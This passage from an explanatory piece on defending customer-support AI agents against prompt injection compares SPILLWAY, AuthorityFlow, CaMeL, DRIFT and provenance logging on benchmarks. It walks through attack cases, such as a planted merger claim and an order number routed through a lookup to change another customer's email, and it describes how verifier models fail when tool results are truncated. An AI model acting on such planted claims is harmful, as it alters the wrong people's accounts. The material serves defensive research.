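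Another sanitizer rule removes claims that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account number. These claims closely resemble Ana's story about a merger. The team wrote this rule and some others after seeing four examples from a newer set of attacks. SPILLWAY then stopped all 389 attacks in that set, up from about 99%. On two further sets of 144 attacks that the team had not used to write the rules, two attacks succeeded in one set and none in the other. A shop that adopted such a rule would also hide true reports of merged accounts from its agent.

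In a tougher test, the team used attacks written by a model trained for that task with reinforcement learning. These succeeded 56.8% of the time against undefended GPT-4o-mini and 0.6% of the time against SPILLWAY, but the model didn't adapt them to SPILLWAY. Changing the wording wouldn't get a new address past the lookup, so an attacker who knew the system would probably focus on editable typed fields, the delegation rules and the local model.

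### Deciding which source may establish which fact

AuthorityFlow, the defence by Wang and colleagues, can treat two sentences in the same ticket differently. It builds on their relation between sources and facts, which sets out which facts each source may establish. For example, a ticket description may establish which new address Ana wants but not whose account the ticket concerns.

AuthorityFlow divides each tool result into spans, pieces of text with a single origin and the same rules about who can edit them. It gives each span a base authority level of high, low or unknown. A claim inside a span that it comes from the shop can't raise that level. AuthorityFlow then works out which source may decide which fact, using the user's request, the tool descriptions and the spans. It freezes that relation, written Â, before it examines any proposed argument.

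When the agent requests a tool call, AuthorityFlow lists the facts f₁, f₂ and so on that each argument depends on, including intermediate ones. For each fact fᵢ it collects the evidence Eᵢ and applies two tests:

V(fᵢ) = S(Eᵢ, fᵢ) ∧ Auth(Eᵢ, fᵢ)

S is 1 if the evidence supports the fact, no matter who wrote the evidence. Auth is 1 if Â allows every source of that evidence to decide the fact. The symbol ∧ means "and", so V is 1 only when S and Auth are both 1. An argument passes if V is 1 for all its facts, and the call runs only if every argument that matters to the task passes.

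For Ana's ticket, the tests should come out like this:

| Proposed argument | Evidence | S | Auth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| customer_id = C-2077 | Ana's sentence about the merger | 1 | 0 | Blocked |
| customer_id = C-2077 | The ticket's typed customer field, which contains C-1041 | 0 | 1 | Blocked |
| customer_id = C-1041 | The ticket's typed customer field | 1 | 1 | Accepted |
| new_email = ana.new@example.com | Ana's request in the description | 1 | 1 | Accepted |

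AuthorityFlow should therefore let the agent change Ana's address without a special form but block the same change on Ben's account. It should catch the trick with order O-7730 because it also checks the intermediate facts.

### Results on FactAuthBench

Wang and colleagues also ran CaMeL, DRIFT and AuthorityFlow on FactAuthBench's 144 cases. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack, and utility under attack is the share completed despite one:

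| Defence | Benign utility, Qwen3.6-27B | Benign utility, GPT-4o | Utility under attack, Qwen3.6-27B | Utility under attack, GPT-4o | Attacks that succeed, Qwen3.6-27B | Attacks that succeed, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.28% | 81.94% | 3.47% | 27.78% | 93.06% | 57.64% |
| CaMeL | 43.75% | 39.58% | 29.17% | 26.39% | 0.69% | 2.08% |
| DRIFT | 86.11% | 79.86% | 44.44% | 36.81% | 39.58% | 37.50% |
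| AuthorityFlow | 82.64% | 73.61% | 27.08% | 20.83% | 9.03% | 5.56% |
| AuthorityFlow with purification | 84.72% | 75.00% | 58.33% | 60.42% | 9.03% | 5.56% |

With Qwen3.6-27B, one attack out of 144 succeeded against CaMeL and 13 succeeded against AuthorityFlow, but CaMeL failed at more than half of the ordinary tasks. DRIFT preserved most ordinary work but let through far more attacks than it did on AgentDojo, probably because its checklist can lock in a value stated in the user's request but not one that the agent has to find later.

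On its own, AuthorityFlow blocks suspicious calls, which often leaves the user's task unfinished. An extra step, purification, proposes a corrected value that must pass the same tests. It more than doubled the number of tasks completed under attack without letting any more attacks through. A shop could also pass blocked tasks to staff.

At the Qwen rates, the hypothetical shop with 10,000 tickets a day and 50 planted values would see about one wrong call every three days with CaMeL and 4.5 a day with AuthorityFlow. But the agent would also fail to complete about 4,650 more tickets a day with CaMeL than with no defence, compared with about 760 more with AuthorityFlow. Few shops would accept CaMeL's extra failures across all requests, but they might accept them for a few risky actions, such as changing the address that receives password resets.

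Wang and colleagues also removed parts of AuthorityFlow one at a time:

| Version, with Qwen3.6-27B | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 82.64% | 27.08% | 9.03% |
| Without source authorization | 86.81% | 21.53% | 62.50% |
| Without semantic support | 84.03% | 22.92% | 28.47% |
| Without tracing through intermediate facts | 56.94% | 13.89% | 11.81% |
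| Without task-specific authority | 59.72% | 27.08% | 7.64% |

Removing source authorization did by far the most damage to security. Without it, the system checks only whether the text supports the value, and an attacker can easily write text that does. Semantic support also matters, because without it the agent can cite a trustworthy record for something the record doesn't show. The last two parts mainly keep ordinary requests working. Without tracing, the system can't follow a legitimate value through several lookups, so it blocks many valid requests.

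### A model as the verifier

AuthorityFlow's formula looks like a fixed rule, but a language model supplies the answers. When Wang and colleagues changed that model while testing AuthorityFlow, the results changed considerably:

| Verifying model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 82.64% | 27.08% | 9.03% |
| GPT-4o | 75.69% | 22.92% | 15.28% |
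| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.50% | 10.42% | 24.31% |

Llama-3.3-70B, the larger of the two open models here, did worst on all three measures. Wang and colleagues suggest that a verifier may work better when it matches the agent's model. They also say that making the verifier resist more complex attacks remains a problem. Freezing the source relation prevents later text from changing it, but the spans used to build it can already contain Ana's text. If a model misreads her description at that stage, the system will apply the mistake consistently.

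Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, found a more general weakness in models that check tool arguments. They placed the source of a correct value past the point where the software cut off a long tool result, and left a wrong value visible. They then measured how often each of four models scored a correct value above an incorrect one, with 50% expected by chance. The models did so 92% to nearly 100% of the time when the source was visible, and 40% to 49% of the time when it wasn't. When the three models that could take the full history received it, they scored the correct value higher at least 98% of the time.

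A verifier in Carla's assistant could fail in the same way if the software shortened the ticket, keeping Ana's claim but dropping the typed customer field. Ma and colleagues didn't test AuthorityFlow, and its source check might still reject the claim. The shop can avoid this problem by always including the fields that the software itself filled in.

They also propose a remedy called DEREF, in which a separate model reads the full history without seeing the proposed value and writes down what the value should be. Given that note, the four models were right at least 98% of the time in the hidden-source test. But the wrong values in their tests came from model errors, altered calls and other samples, not from attackers. A model that believed Ana's story about a merger might write C-2077 in the note, and the verifier would probably accept that number. For customer_id, the shop's software can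 read the expected number from the session and compare it directly with the one in the call.

### Who ran the tests

None of these comparisons is independent. Wang and colleagues designed both AuthorityFlow and the benchmark on which it did well. Lim and colleagues compared SPILLWAY with its rivals but did not run CaMeL. All the CaMeL results above come from teams with a competing system. CaMeL depends on handwritten policies, so a team with less experience of it could easily get worse results than its developers would.

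Reported attack success rates can vary with who runs the test. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-4o-mini, Li and colleagues report that 4.9% of attacks succeeded against DRIFT, while Lim and colleagues report 11.1%. Both teams used the standard attack and ran DRIFT's own code, but other parts of their set-ups may have differed.

Nobody appears to have tested SPILLWAY on FactAuthBench, and of the missing comparisons, that one would be the most useful to a shop. SPILLWAY's lookup should stop many changed account numbers, but the benchmark's honest tasks might require values from free text, and SPILLWAY would refuse some of those. Most of the tested agents ran on older or smaller models, so the exact rates may not apply to a current frontier model.

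### What the log has to record

Some wrong arguments will get past these checks, and the shop then has to find out how. Suppose Ana used order O-7730 to get Ben's email address changed. An ordinary log shows that the agent opened her ticket, called find_customer and then called update_email. It doesn't show that the customer number passed to update_email came from find_customer, or that the order number passed to find_customer came from Ana's description.

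*Agent-Sentry* (2026), another provenance system, records this by storing each argument with its value and the identifiers of its sources. The records form a graph, which an investigator can follow backwards from the harmful call:

ticket T-3120 → order_id → find_customer → customer_id → update_email

If a source identifier doesn't match any earlier call or the user's request, the system treats the value as hostile. This is a sensible default because an investigator couldn't later explain where the value came from.

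*Agent-Sentry* also counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row led to a value. That count would miss Ana's trick if the shop classed find_customer as trusted, because any trusted tool resets it to zero. The full graph still leads back to the ticket. But its nodes are whole tool calls, so an arrow from the ticket doesn't show whether the value came from the customer field or from Ana's description. The shop should also record which field the value came from.

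A useful record of the call would contain at least the following:

| What to record | In this case | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Person and case | Carla, ticket T-3120, customer C-1041 | Shows that the call concerned a different customer |
| Exact call | update_email(C-2077, ana.new@example.com) | Shows what ran, whatever the agent told Carla |
| Source of each argument | C-2077 from find_customer; the address from Ana's description | Lets staff follow the value back |
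| Source of each earlier argument | O-7730 from Ana's description | Reveals where the false claim entered |
| Text as the model received it | The ticket description at that moment | Preserves the evidence if Ana edits the ticket |
| How the software identified the source | Exact match, tracked variable or a model's judgement | Shows how far to trust the entry |
| Checks and approvals | Which checks passed and whether Carla confirmed the change | Shows which safeguard failed |
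| Previous value | ben@example.com | Lets staff restore it |

The entry on how the software identified the source is easy to overlook. CaMeL's interpreter can trace where a variable came from because it moved the data itself. In an ordinary agent loop, the model writes the argument as new text, and the software has to infer the source. An exact match may point to several places, and a model's guess may be wrong. When Fan and colleagues inferred sources automatically for PACT on 20 real tools, they were right 77.4% of the time. If a log presents such guesses as facts, an investigator could end up looking at the wrong ticket.

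Correctly tracing an argument to a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence caused the call. In their survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish what software can record directly, such as which tool ran, from cause and effect, which usually requires a further test. To find out whether Ana's sentence mattered, the shop would have to rerun the session without it, probably several times because the model's output varies. The shop would need the full context, the model version and its settings. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, since a model can cite a record it didn't use or act on one it never mentions. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend prioritizing the ability to rerun sessions over recording every token when the budget is limited.

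The survey also distinguishes ordinary logs from tamper-evident ones, which reveal later changes. It found no report of tamper-evident logs in the agent monitoring and provenance systems it reviewed. The shop can at least send its records to a separate system that the agent can't write to and most staff can't edit. Those records will contain customers' messages and addresses, so they need their own access limits and deletion date. If the shop later lets an agent read the logs to help investigate incidents, those logs will include Ana's ticket.
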